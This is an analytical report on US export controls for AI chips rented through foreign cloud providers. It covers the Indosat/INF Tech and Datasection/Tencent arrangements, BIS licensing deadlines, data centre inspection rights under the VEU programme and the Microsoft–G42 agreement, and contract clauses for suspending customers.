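According to Fudzilla's summary of a November 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation of INF Tech, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. In mid-2024 Aivres sold 32 racks of servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304. Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech as the customer.

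PC Gamer says the chips made their way to China, but other accounts place them in Jakarta. Indosat owned and ran the servers, and INF Tech was the end user. INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health care, told the Journal that it did no military research and complied with US export controls.

Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's sale to Aivres took place inside the United States, so it was not an export. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia did not generally require a licence at the time, and under BIS's 2009 opinion Indosat could rent out computing power without exporting anything. Aivres was not on BIS's Entity List, although a third of its parent company belonged to Inspur, a Chinese server company that BIS added to the list in 2023.

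Aivres's sale to Indosat is the step most open to challenge, because BIS's 2023 rule requires a licence for chips sent abroad for Chinese-headquartered companies. If the seller finds the Chinese customer before it sells the servers, BIS can more easily argue that the chips were "for" that customer and not for Indosat's own cloud business.

An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026) reports that Aivres's exports through Southeast Asia have prompted US federal investigations. It describes Aivres as a renamed subsidiary of Inspur, which seems inconsistent with Inspur holding a one-third stake. The size of the stake could matter if BIS revives its suspended rule on affiliates of companies on US restricted-party lists, because that rule applies only at 50% ownership or more.

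### Tencent and Datasection

Datasection, a listed Japanese company that used to sell marketing services, owns the chips in the other arrangement. In July 2025 it announced that it was buying 625 servers with 5,000 B200s from GIGA Computing of Taiwan, after a request from a potential client (Datasection, 2025). Six days later it had an order for them. *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (Datasection, 2025) states that the company had "indirectly" signed a service agreement for a data centre in Osaka, worth $135.3 million a year, or about $3.09 per chip-hour. The notice names the intermediary, NowNaw Japan, but describes the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers.

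Datasection announced another large order through NowNaw Japan in October 2025, and its *(Change to Disclosure Items) Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) revised the earlier disclosure. The company was also preparing a cluster of 10,000 of the newer B300 chips in Sydney. DIGITIMES reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Inventec supplied the cluster.

The Financial Times identified the customer as Tencent in December 2025, citing people familiar with the deal. It put the contracts at more than $1.2 billion and said Tencent works with Datasection through a third party, according to a passage quoted by Wccftech. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* reports that Barron's also named Tencent. Nvidia replied that the export rules allow such clouds outside controlled countries "by design". Asked whether Tencent was the customer, Datasection's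 chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable.

Exports of these chips to Japan and Australia needed no licence, and Tencent is not on the Entity List. But here too the provider had a prospective customer before it bought the servers. If the "potential client" was Tencent or was acting for it, BIS could make the same argument about GIGA Computing's sale as about Aivres's.

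### What each supplier could know and stop

| Contract | Public terms | What the supplier could know | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to Aivres (sale) | None | The buyer; later users only if Aivres had to name them | Future deliveries and support |
| Aivres to Indosat (sale) | Reported price only | INF Tech's identity, since Aivres reportedly found it | Delivery, then spare parts and repairs |
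| Indosat to INF Tech (rental) | None | The customer; its owners and use only if it had to disclose them | Access, though its right to do so is unknown |
| GIGA Computing to Datasection (sale) | Number of servers | The buyer; the potential client only if Datasection named it | Future deliveries and support |
| Datasection to NowNaw Japan (services) | Yearly value; reported length | The customer's identity; its use only if NowNaw had to report it | Access, with a reported right to cancel |
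| NowNaw Japan to Tencent (services) | None | The customer; its own users only if Tencent had to name them | Unknown, and it needs Datasection to block access |

Neither provider seems to have been deceived about its customer. Indosat reportedly knew about INF Tech before it bought the racks, and Datasection could describe its customer to investors. Both could therefore find it hard to deny knowledge under the EAR, even if their contracts let them ask their customers very little.

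Datasection has no known contract with Tencent. To get information from Tencent, it has to ask NowNaw Japan, which can demand an answer only if its own contract allows that. Tencent also rents out cloud services, so the end user of some chips in the Osaka cluster may be one of Tencent's customers. To find out, Datasection would need Tencent to tell NowNaw Japan, and NowNaw Japan to pass the information on.

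MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025) reports that the contracts run for three years with a possible two-year extension, and that Datasection can cancel them. The wording of the cancellation clause is not public, so it could cover any change in US policy or only a law that makes the service illegal. Under the November 2026 rule, Datasection's ability to cancel without paying damages could depend on which the clause covers.

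### What the February deadline requires

Both arrangements far exceed the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. At the B200's rating of 36,000 TPP per chip, INF Tech's 2,304 chips total about 83 million TPP. The actual figure is somewhat higher because chips in this type of rack run faster. The 5,000 chips in Datasection's Osaka order total 180 million TPP. For either arrangement, if it was already running at this scale when BIS published the rule, the deadline for a licence is 17 February 2027.

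#### Seeking a licence

Indosat and Datasection are the obvious applicants because they own the servers, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers only to the "data center" in its 90-day provision. BIS will probably want to know who controls the customer, who else uses the chips and what they run. The provider therefore needs a right to that information, permission to give it to BIS, and a promise that the customer will answer follow-up questions promptly.

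Passing questions along a chain of contracts takes time. If NowNaw Japan has ten business days to forward a question and Tencent has ten more to answer it, a single round could take four weeks out of a period that had 74 days left in early December. The contract also has to specify what happens if BIS has not decided by the deadline. The provider could suspend the service until BIS decides, but without a clause on payment the two sides will probably disagree about who pays for the idle chips.

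An application may also draw attention to the original sale, so Indosat would first want Aivres's records of how it classified the servers and why it thought it needed no licence. A buyer can insist on those records only if the purchase contract gives it the right.

#### Reducing capacity

Cutting the service to just below the threshold would leave INF Tech with four of its 32 racks, or 288 chips. In Osaka, the customer could keep 41 of 625 servers, which at the original price would bring in about $8.9 million a year instead of $135.3 million. A right to reduce capacity can save a contract that is slightly over the threshold, but in these two cases it would terminate all but a small part of the service. These figures assume that the data centre serves no other Chinese customers.

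Tencent might also be able to use the exception for recommender systems, which its apps use to choose videos and advertisements. If Tencent ran only recommender systems on the cluster, Datasection might not need a licence. Datasection would have to restrict the permitted use by contract, pass the restriction on through NowNaw Japan, and obtain enough evidence to believe that Tencent was complying. INF Tech's work in finance and health care does not obviously fit the exception.

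#### Leaving the contract

Missing the deadline puts future chip supplies at risk but may not make the service unlawful, so a provider that wants to end the contract needs a termination right that does not depend on illegality. The clause should also name US export law, because if Indonesian or Japanese law governs the contract, a court might not treat an American regulation as an excuse for failing to perform.

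Malaysia has advised its data centre operators not to host or serve seven companies on US blacklists, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Because this is advice rather than a prohibition, an operator that follows it needs a clause allowing termination at a government's request.

Datasection would have to end its contract with NowNaw Japan in a way that also lets NowNaw Japan out of its contract with Tencent. If Datasection could leave on 30 days' notice but NowNaw Japan owed Tencent 90 days, NowNaw Japan would be in breach for 60 days and might sue Datasection for the damages it had to pay Tencent. Matching the termination grounds and notice periods in the two contracts avoids this.

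If Datasection lost the customer in Osaka, whose contract is worth $135.3 million a year, three months without a replacement would cost it about $34 million in revenue. *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), an article on data centre investment in Southeast Asia from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, predicts that banks will reassess loans to operators whose customers include ByteDance and Tencent, and perhaps demand more protection.

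### What has happened since

Datasection has kept expanding. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* reports that nearly all the company's AI infrastructure revenue comes through a single intermediary. For the financial year to March 2027, Datasection forecasts ¥34.2 billion from its first Australian project and ¥15.9 billion from a cluster in Bangkok. Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre* says the Bangkok chips are for a US-based customer.

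These plans make BIS's threat more serious, because a company that is still buying chips has more to lose from export restrictions than one whose data centres are complete. Datasection could put the American customer's cluster at risk if it kept serving Tencent without a licence. Thailand is also one of the five countries for which new shipments now need a licence. Datasection is Japanese, so if the provider rather than its tenant counts as the end user of rented chips, an American customer would not be enough to qualify it for the exclusion for US-headquartered companies.

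It is unclear how much of Tencent's reported capacity was in use when the rule took effect. MEXC said in December 2025 that thousands of chips near Osaka were already running for Tencent. But w.media describes a different site, with 5,000 B300s at Inzai near Tokyo, as Datasection's first project in Japan, due to start operating in stages from July 2026. It also reports that late deliveries had delayed the Sydney data centre. Datasection was still updating investors on the first order on 14 August (*Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter*, 2026).

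Each cluster's start date matters because the 90 days apply only to data centres that were already supplying significant computing power before 19 November. Datasection would need a licence before opening a new site of this size to Tencent. It would probably also need one to add chips at a site that was already running, since BIS gives the 90 days to providers that want to continue a service, not enlarge it.

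Indonesia has promised to enforce the new rule, according to Huxiu. As of early December 2026, neither Indosat nor Datasection was known to have announced a licence application, a reduction in capacity or an exit because of the rule.

### Microsoft's 2023 settlement

The closest US enforcement precedent involves software sold through resellers. On 6 April 2023, Microsoft settled with the Treasury and Commerce Departments over sales to blocked or listed parties and to customers in Cuba, Iran, Syria, Russia and Crimea. In its enforcement release, Treasury counted 1,339 apparent sanctions violations between 2012 and 2019, involving about $12.1 million in sales and services. Most involved blocked Russian companies or people in Crimea. Commerce alleged seven violations of the EAR, in which Microsoft's Russian subsidiary helped arrange software for two organisations on the Entity List.

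Microsoft agreed to pay the Treasury about $2.98 million. Commerce set a penalty of $347,631 but credited $276,382 of it on condition that Microsoft met the terms of the Treasury settlement. The penalties totaled about $3.3 million before the credit and $3.05 million after it.

Under some of its volume-licensing programmes, Microsoft sold through intermediaries that found and negotiated with customers. It did not always get complete or accurate information about who those customers were. Its screening also missed unlisted companies owned by someone on a sanctions list, as well as some names written in Cyrillic. In one case, after Microsoft rejected a subsidiary of a blocked Russian construction company, employees in Russia arranged orders for the subsidiary under a pseudonym.

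The Treasury could have sought up to about $404.6 million. It settled for less than 1% of that, partly because Microsoft reported the violations itself, investigated them and cooperated. Microsoft also closed the blocked customers' accounts, improved its screening and its research into who owned its customers, trained staff, and dismissed or disciplined the employees involved.

#### What carries over to chip rental

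Under US sanctions, the Treasury can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew about a violation. Missing information from a reseller is therefore a poor defence for an American provider if the reseller rents GPUs to a blocked company. Section 744.24, by contrast, requires knowledge, but BIS could still infer it if the provider let the reseller leave the end-user column blank.

A name check would not reveal that an unlisted Singapore company has a parent in Shenzhen, just as Microsoft's screening missed subsidiaries of blocked companies. The pseudonym shows that a provider's own staff can also be a risk, since a salesperson who earns a commission on a 1,000-chip order has a reason not to ask who is behind it. Someone outside the sales team should approve end users and be able to refuse them.

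Microsoft's penalties are a less useful guide to what a chip provider might pay, because its cases mostly concerned sanctions and its seven EAR violations involved software supplied to listed organisations. A provider under § 744.24 would also face a different kind of loss, since the chips for one rental can cost $100 million and BIS can restrict the provider's future supplies.

### Making resellers disclose end users

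A reseller that is an intermediary for one customer, as NowNaw Japan appears to be, has only one name to disclose. Most resellers have many customers and a good commercial reason to keep their names secret, because the provider could offer those customers a lower price. A disclosure duty is therefore easier to negotiate if the provider promises to use the names only for compliance and not to solicit those customers for a fixed period. The reseller could also give the names to an outside accountant, who would check ownership and tell the provider only which customers need attention.

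Exempting small customers from disclosure can hide a breach of the threshold. Suppose a reseller has 40 Chinese customers with 20 H100s each. Together they have 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP. Under the cautious reading of § 744.24, which adds all D:5 and Macau customers together, the provider needs a licence. The reseller should therefore report the total available to such customers, even if it names only the larger ones. Names are also useful because they let the provider identify a company that rents 400 H100s from each of two resellers, which neither report would show as a customer with 800.

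The reseller's duty to report end users has to apply before it opens an account. If the reseller reports only quarterly, a Chinese company could rent 1,000 chips in January and the provider might not learn of it until April. A workable arrangement is for the reseller to submit each large end user's headquarters, ultimate parent and maximum number of chips in advance, and to wait for approval. Smaller customers can start at once, as long as the chips rented to D:5 and Macau companies stay within a fixed total.

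If the reseller uses its own software to divide one large cluster among its tenants, the provider may be able to switch off only the whole cluster, even if it knows from the reseller's disclosures which tenant is a problem. The reseller then has to promise to remove that tenant within hours of a request and to keep records of which tenant had which chips. If the reseller does not act in time, the provider needs the right to suspend it, even though that would also cut off the reseller's other customers.

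## Inspection rights: the validated data centre programme and the Microsoft–G42 agreement

A provider that requires its resellers to name their end users still has to verify the names. In October 2024 BIS published rules creating the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) programme, which would let US officials check at the data centre who was using the chips. An operator that joined could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it would disclose its customers, report on their use and admit inspectors. Six months earlier, Microsoft and G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi, had announced a private agreement with a similar purpose. They have disclosed only parts of it.

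### What an operator promises BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the programme's rules in the Federal Register (2024), extending an older scheme for trusted companies in China and India. Data centres can apply if they are in a country to which exports of advanced chips require a licence, unless that country is in Country Group D:5. According to BIS, a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments decides on applications. The committee also considers whether the host country's government has given the United States assurances about safe and secure use of the chips.

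The operator has these main duties:

- **Customers and ownership.** It lists its current and potential customers and describes its own ownership. It also discloses dealings with governments, armed forces and companies on BIS's restricted-party lists.
- **Security.** It explains who can enter the building or log in, how it records and monitors activity, how it identifies tenants, and how much computing power each type of use needs.
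- **Suppliers.** It plans how to keep Chinese-made equipment out of the data centre and Chinese vendors out of its supply chain.
- **Location.** It uses the chips only at its own facility. It may move them within the country only to another of its approved sites, and needs separate permission to send them abroad.
- **Reports.** Every six months it gives BIS an inventory of the chips, the dates they arrived, a description of how it is using the computing power, and a list of customers with a description of each one's use.
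- **Changes.** It promptly tells BIS about any material change to what it said in its application.
- **Records and inspections.** It keeps records and lets US officials review them on site. BIS reviews records periodically and can also ask to see them at any time.

BIS can add conditions to each approval. Its examples include barring anyone who works for an Entity List company and limiting the computing power that goes to "entities or countries of concern". In 2024, BIS gave no number for that limit.

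The location rule is awkward for GPU companies that rent space in someone else's building, because BIS does not define "own facility". It also affects lenders, because if a lender seizes the chips and sells them to another operator in the same country, the original operator's VEU status does not cover the transfer.

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the status in whole or in part, and the rule does not limit the grounds or guarantee a notice period. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would remove the Chinese factories of the South Korean chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix from the older scheme after 120 days. It called their status a loophole and did not accuse them of breaking the scheme's conditions. An operator can therefore lose its authorisation without failing an inspection. It needs a right to suspend or reduce service when that happens, even if neither it nor the tenant is at fault.

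### What the AI Diffusion Rule changed

BIS rewrote the programme three months later in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence for advanced chips in every country, so many more data centres would have wanted VEU status. An exception for small orders covered up to 26.9 million TPP, which the White House put at about 1,700 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes the revised programme as a way for data centre owners to import more chips.

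The rule split the programme in two. A Universal VEU could build data centres anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries under a single authorisation, if it limited how much of its computing power it placed in each region. For example, it could put no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close US allies. A National VEU received approval for a particular country, with a cap that would have risen to about 320,000 H100s per company by the end of 2027.

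Under both versions, the company that owned the chips had to apply. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice for companies that file export data, explains that an owner that could not certify all the required information itself had to identify the other companies involved in running the data centre. A GPU company renting space would therefore have needed the building operator's cooperation. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives 15 January 2026 as the start of baseline security duties for VEUs. BIS never enforced the rule, so those duties had no practical effect.

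The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster identifies two parts that BIS kept, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. Neither concerns data centre authorisations, so the Universal and National categories appear to be gone. A separate rule created the original validated data centre programme, and BIS does not mention abolishing it in its summary of the November changes. The programme probably survives in its 2024 form, but an operator should confirm this with BIS before relying on it.

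If the programme survives, the November rule has made it more useful. Advanced chips now generally need a licence in five more countries, including Malaysia, so data centres there should be eligible. But VEU status would not let them serve large Chinese customers freely, because the programme forbids using the chips for any activity described in part 744 of the EAR, which includes § 744.24.

### Why tenants have to agree in advance

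Suppose a validated operator in Johor has 4,000 H100s. It rents 1,000 of them as bare-metal servers to a Korean company, which keeps them in a locked cage, and another 1,000 to a reseller in Singapore with 30 customers. US officials arrive to compare the operator's July report with what is happening in the building.

The operator can show them purchase records, invoices and its own network data. But if the Korean company controls the cage, the operator may need that company's permission to let anyone in. The records of who logged in to the bare-metal servers are in the tenant's software. The reseller keeps its customers' ownership documents in Singapore, outside the data centre.

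The rule gives BIS no direct right to any of this. Exporters, others who ship or transfer the chips, and the validated operator must allow reviews. These reviews centre on the operator's certifications and reports, although the operator separately agrees to inspections of its compliance with BIS's conditions. If an operator promises BIS more than its tenants have agreed to, it may have to either breach a rental contract or lose its authorisation.

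The rental contract needs to cover at least the following:

- **Premises.** The tenant admits the operator and accompanying US officials to its cages, and to any office where it keeps end-user records.
- **Logs.** The tenant keeps records of logins and of which user had which chips, and produces them on request. Training data, model weights and users' conversations stay outside this duty.
- **End-user records.** A reseller provides each customer's headquarters, ultimate parent and number of chips, with the documents it used to check them.
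- **Consent to disclosure.** The tenant lets the operator give specified information to BIS and the other departments on the committee. Privacy and data laws may limit what this consent can achieve.
- **Timing.** The tenant answers early enough for the operator to meet BIS's deadlines.
- **Flow-down.** A reseller obtains the same permissions from its own customers.
- **Refusal.** The operator can suspend a tenant that blocks an inspection, without first proving that the tenant broke export law.
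- **Cost.** The contract states who pays for staff time, copying and any interruption to the service.

BIS requires the report for January to June by 15 July, which leaves only 15 days to collect information from the whole chain. An operator might require its reseller's figures by 7 July, and the reseller might require its customers' figures by 3 July. A large customer's change of parent company has to be reported to the operator sooner, because it may be a material change that the operator has to report promptly.

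The cost clause matters most if inspectors need to disconnect machines. Taking the Korean company's 1,000 H100s offline for a day would cost about $48,000 in rent at $2 per GPU-hour, and an interrupted training run could cost the tenant more. The parties can reduce the risk of such losses by agreeing that officials will read serial numbers and logs while the servers keep running, unless BIS specifically requires otherwise.

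### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 would run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. Members of Congress had raised concerns about G42's links with Chinese companies, so the arrangement also needed to satisfy the US government.

Despite its name, Microsoft and G42 described the accompanying Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement as a binding agreement that the companies had developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments and backed with assurances to both. It is therefore unclear whether either government could enforce the agreement itself.

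#### What is public

**KYC and use.** Microsoft told Reuters in May 2024 that G42 would check who was using Microsoft's technology and would not let Chinese companies use it to train AI models. That promise is stricter than § 744.24 in that it sets no minimum amount of computing power, but it covers only training, while the November rule also covers running finished models.

The New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Smith told Reuters that the companies were still working out how to protect model weights. One option was a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with tighter limits on who could enter.

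According to Reuters, Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Arbitration lets Microsoft avoid suing in the UAE, and an international treaty makes the awards enforceable in most countries where G42 might have assets. A fixed penalty also helps because Microsoft would struggle to prove what it had lost if a Chinese company trained a model on the chips.

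Microsoft and G42's 2024 announcements do not specify who would inspect G42, how often or at whose expense. As the cloud operator, Microsoft could measure much of the computing use itself, but it would need G42's files to check the identity and ownership of customers that dealt only with G42.

The penalties' effect depends on whether Microsoft is willing to impose them. Microsoft owns part of G42, so a large penalty would reduce the value of its own investment. But Microsoft also needs export licences for its business around the world, so overlooking a serious breach could cost it far more than its stake in G42 is worth.

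#### How chip licences built on it

Exports of these chips to the UAE still required a licence, even with the companies' agreement in place. In December 2024 Axios reported that the US government had approved exports to a Microsoft-run data centre in the UAE. The licence required Microsoft to keep out staff of Entity List companies and of any organisation headquartered in China, among others. This made the access restrictions licence conditions, which BIS could enforce directly against Microsoft.

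Microsoft said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it assemble the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, and that Commerce had approved another 60,400 A100 equivalents in September 2025. If Microsoft calculated these by processing performance, the total of 81,900 comes to about 409 million TPP, since an A100 has a TPP of 4,992. D:5 and Macau companies could pass the threshold in § 744.24 by using less than 3% of that capacity, so even a small reseller in the building could matter.

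Later that month Commerce authorised G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. For those chips, G42 has duties under that authorisation as well as its promises to Microsoft.

#### What remains secret

Neither company has published the full agreement. The undisclosed terms include the size of the penalties, the test for deciding whether a customer is Chinese, the time G42 has to correct a breach, and whether either government receives inspection results. Outsiders also cannot tell whether G42's own customers have agreed to inspections. The licence conditions are mostly confidential too, so the agreement is a useful model for penalties and arbitration but helps little in drafting an audit clause.

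### Who should inspect

The two arrangements rely on different inspectors. A provider can also use an ordinary audit clause in its customer contracts or send an outside auditor.

| | US government under the VEU programme | Microsoft under the G42 agreement | Provider under an audit clause | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspector may see | Operator's records of chips, customers and use, on site | Not public | Whatever the contract lists | Whatever the contract lists, with names hidden from the provider if agreed |
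| How often | Periodically and whenever BIS asks | Not public | Oracle's terms allow one a year; Microsoft's require 30 days' notice | Often once a year, with extra checks after a warning sign |
| Who pays | Rule does not say; operator normally bears its own costs | Not public | For the parties to agree; often the customer if the audit finds a serious breach | For the parties to agree |
| What failure triggers | Changes to the authorisation or its loss; penalties for violations | Financial penalties and London arbitration | Correction, suspension or termination, as agreed | A report on which the provider has to act |

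A government inspector can check a customer list against intelligence that no private company has, but usually cannot suspend a tenant in Johor. The provider can suspend the tenant the same day, but it would lose rent and may prefer to accept a weak explanation. An outside auditor would not lose rent, but it depends on whoever hires it for future work. The contract can reduce that dependence by letting the provider choose the auditor from a list that both sides approved and by requiring the auditor to send its report to both sides at the same time.

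US chip rules already require private checks of hardware. Under the January 2026 rule on H200 sales (Federal Register, 2026), a qualified outside laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States. Checking a chip's specifications is much easier than checking who controls a company. Many cloud providers also commission SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess their security controls. An accountant can test whether a reseller follows its KYC procedure, but a standard report does not verify each customer's ultimate parent, so the provider has to request that work separately.

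A large provider will probably need more than one type of inspection. A yearly outside audit can test a reseller's procedures, but when the provider learns of a possible Chinese parent company, it needs the ownership documents within days. Government access should have its own clause, because the provider cannot promise that BIS will keep to a yearly limit or give 30 days' notice.

### Objections to inspections

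#### Confidentiality

Tenants may not want a foreign government, or a provider that competes with them, to know what they are building. Even a short description of a tenant's use can reveal a new product. The VEU rule partly addresses this concern by letting an applicant leave out its customer list if there is "a legal prohibition or other such exceptional circumstances". The half-yearly reports require customer information "as appropriate", which protects tenants less clearly.

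Most inspections can be done without the tenant's confidential information. A description such as "training a language model on up to 1,000 H100s" gives BIS enough for a first check without revealing the data or the code. An outside auditor can review more sensitive files without showing them to the provider, but the auditor's promise of secrecy may not bind the US government if BIS asks for the underlying records.

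#### Sovereignty

US officials have no general power to search a building in Malaysia or the UAE. An operator in BIS's validated data centre programme agrees by contract to let them in, but local law may still forbid the visit or the transfer of records. The tenant may also be a ministry or hospital that cannot agree to foreign inspection.

The VEU programme deals with this by asking the host government for assurances before BIS approves the data centre. Local officials could also accompany the inspectors. The host government's assurances are less independent when it has close ties to the company. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the UAE's national security adviser when the company made its agreement with Microsoft.

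A government's refusal to allow an inspection can hurt a company that wants to cooperate. Under an October 2022 BIS policy, if a foreign government prevents BIS from checking how a company uses American goods, BIS can begin adding the company to its Unverified List after 60 days. That list restricts exports to companies whose honesty BIS could not confirm. After another 60 days, BIS can begin adding the company to the Entity List. The rental contract should therefore allow suspension whenever an inspection is blocked, even if the tenant did not cause it. It should set a different payment rule for suspensions the tenant did not cause.

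#### Inspection capacity

BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2025. It expected the VEU programme to produce ten applications. If it approved them all, operators would file only 20 half-yearly reports a year. Widespread use in the five newly restricted countries would create far more work, especially if each operator had dozens of large tenants.

Inspectors can reduce the work by sampling, which detects large diversions of hardware well but is much less reliable for small ones. The Johor operator's 4,000 H100s fill 500 servers. If 50 servers were missing, a random check of 30 would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If only five were missing, the chance would fall to about 27%.

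Confirming that every chip is in its rack also cannot reveal who really owns a customer, because a hidden Chinese company can use the chips over the network. To find hidden owners, inspectors have to choose customers by risk, starting with those that have many chips, recent changes of ownership or payments from unrelated companies. The operator can prepare most of this selection from its billing and login records. The checks themselves still require people who can question customers and read foreign company registers, and BIS would need many more of these people if it relied on inspections to enforce § 744.24.

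## Two cut-offs by Microsoft in 2025: Nayara Energy and an Israeli military unit

Providers often act on much less evidence than an inspection would provide. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on the basis of European Union sanctions against the company. In September, it relied on its own business records when it disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after journalists reported that the unit used them for mass surveillance.

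Nayara's cut-off concerned sanctions and the Israeli unit's concerned Microsoft's terms of use, so neither was an export-control case. But a GPU provider that cuts off a customer because of § 744.24 would face similar arguments about notice, evidence and the customer's data, possibly before a court that doesn't accept a US rule as an excuse.

### Nayara Energy

Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49% of Nayara, which the EU added to its sanctions list on 18 July 2025. Microsoft stopped Nayara's email and other cloud services around 22 July, according to *Microsoft Restores Services to Nayara Energy Ahead of Delhi High Court Hearing*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

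Thyagarajan writes in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Microsoft reportedly acted to comply with the EU sanctions. The EU regulation forbids making funds or economic resources available to companies on its sanctions list. It binds EU companies anywhere in the world, and other companies for any business they do wholly or partly in the EU. An American company could therefore be covered if a European subsidiary or data centre helped supply the service, but the Delhi court's orders do not record whether Microsoft argued this.

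Nayara replied that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. It also complained that Microsoft was blocking its access to its own data and to products it had bought under "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

On 28 July Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to make Microsoft continue the service while the parties resolved their dispute. It relied on section 9 of India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets a court order temporary measures before or during arbitration. The court's first order, *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025), granted no injunction but gave Microsoft notice of a hearing two days later.

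Microsoft restored the services just before that hearing. In *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation India Pvt Ltd & Anr* (2025), the judge closed the case, allowed Nayara to file again if necessary and left "all rights and contentions" open. A later order, dated 6 August, let Nayara send Microsoft a list of its remaining grievances and required Microsoft to address them.

The judge never decided whether Microsoft had breached the contract, although Nayara said that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, and WorldECR's headline, *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025), also described the outcome as a ruling for Nayara. The lawsuit may have led Microsoft to restore services sooner, but the orders contain no reason for its change of mind.

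The suspension seems to have done little lasting damage. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) quotes Nayara as saying its data were intact and its business had continued. Nayara did cut its refining, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes that to a shortage of fuel storage and shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

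### The same sanctions under an SAP contract

The German software company SAP also cut off Nayara that month, and that dispute did lead to a ruling. SAP's Indian subsidiary had agreed in 2019 to provide software support. On 24 July 2025 it told Nayara by email that its licence was inactive because of an "export issue", and in another email that day it blamed the EU sanctions.

The contract had a clause for such a situation, which Justice Bansal (2025) quotes in *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr*. The clause makes the software and support subject to the export laws of the EU and several countries, including the United States and Germany. It also frees every SAP company from liability if SAP has to limit, suspend or terminate access "due to applicable Export Law", which the contract defines to include trade sanctions.

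Nayara argued that two Indian companies had made the contract under Indian law, for services in India. SAP India answered that it depended on its German parent's staff, and that EU law requires parent companies to use their best efforts to stop foreign subsidiaries from undermining sanctions. In September 2025, after a preliminary reading of the clause and the EU regulation, Bansal refused to order SAP India to resume the service before the company had filed its reply.

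A year later, on 21 September 2026, another judge of the same court ordered SAP India to restore everything it had provided before the cut-off. According to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026), Justice Vikas Mahajan took the preliminary view that the suspension was a breach, because the agreement gave Indian law priority over conflicting foreign rules. SAP argued that its parent could face criminal liability in Europe. Mahajan replied that the Indian subsidiary was a separate company and could provide the support. Jha's *EU sanctions cannot override contracts* reports that the court called the suspension illegal, but the order was interim and the court has yet to try the case. On 18 November the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported an order that software support to Nayara continue.

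A clause that mentions foreign law can still fail, as SAP's contract shows. The passage SAP relied on limits its liability but does not plainly give it a right to suspend service, and the word "applicable" leaves room to argue over whether EU law applies to an Indian company. Another term gave Indian law priority. A provider that wants to rely on US export law should state in the contract that it may suspend service to comply with that law, including law that binds its parent or suppliers, and that this right prevails over any general clause on local law.

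A GPU provider would have a somewhat better argument than SAP India, because the EAR apply to the chip wherever it is. If the provider's Malaysian subsidiary transfers controlled chips to a restricted use, the subsidiary itself needs the licence, so its argument doesn't have to rely on its parent's risk of prosecution. A Malaysian court could still decide that this is a matter between the provider and the US government, and hold the provider to its contract.

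### The Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The recordings came from mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank, and many were in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft had said in May that an earlier review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. The company opened a new review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to help.

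Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on 25 September that the company's ongoing review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions to cloud storage and AI services. It kept its other contracts with the ministry and continued its cybersecurity work in Israel.

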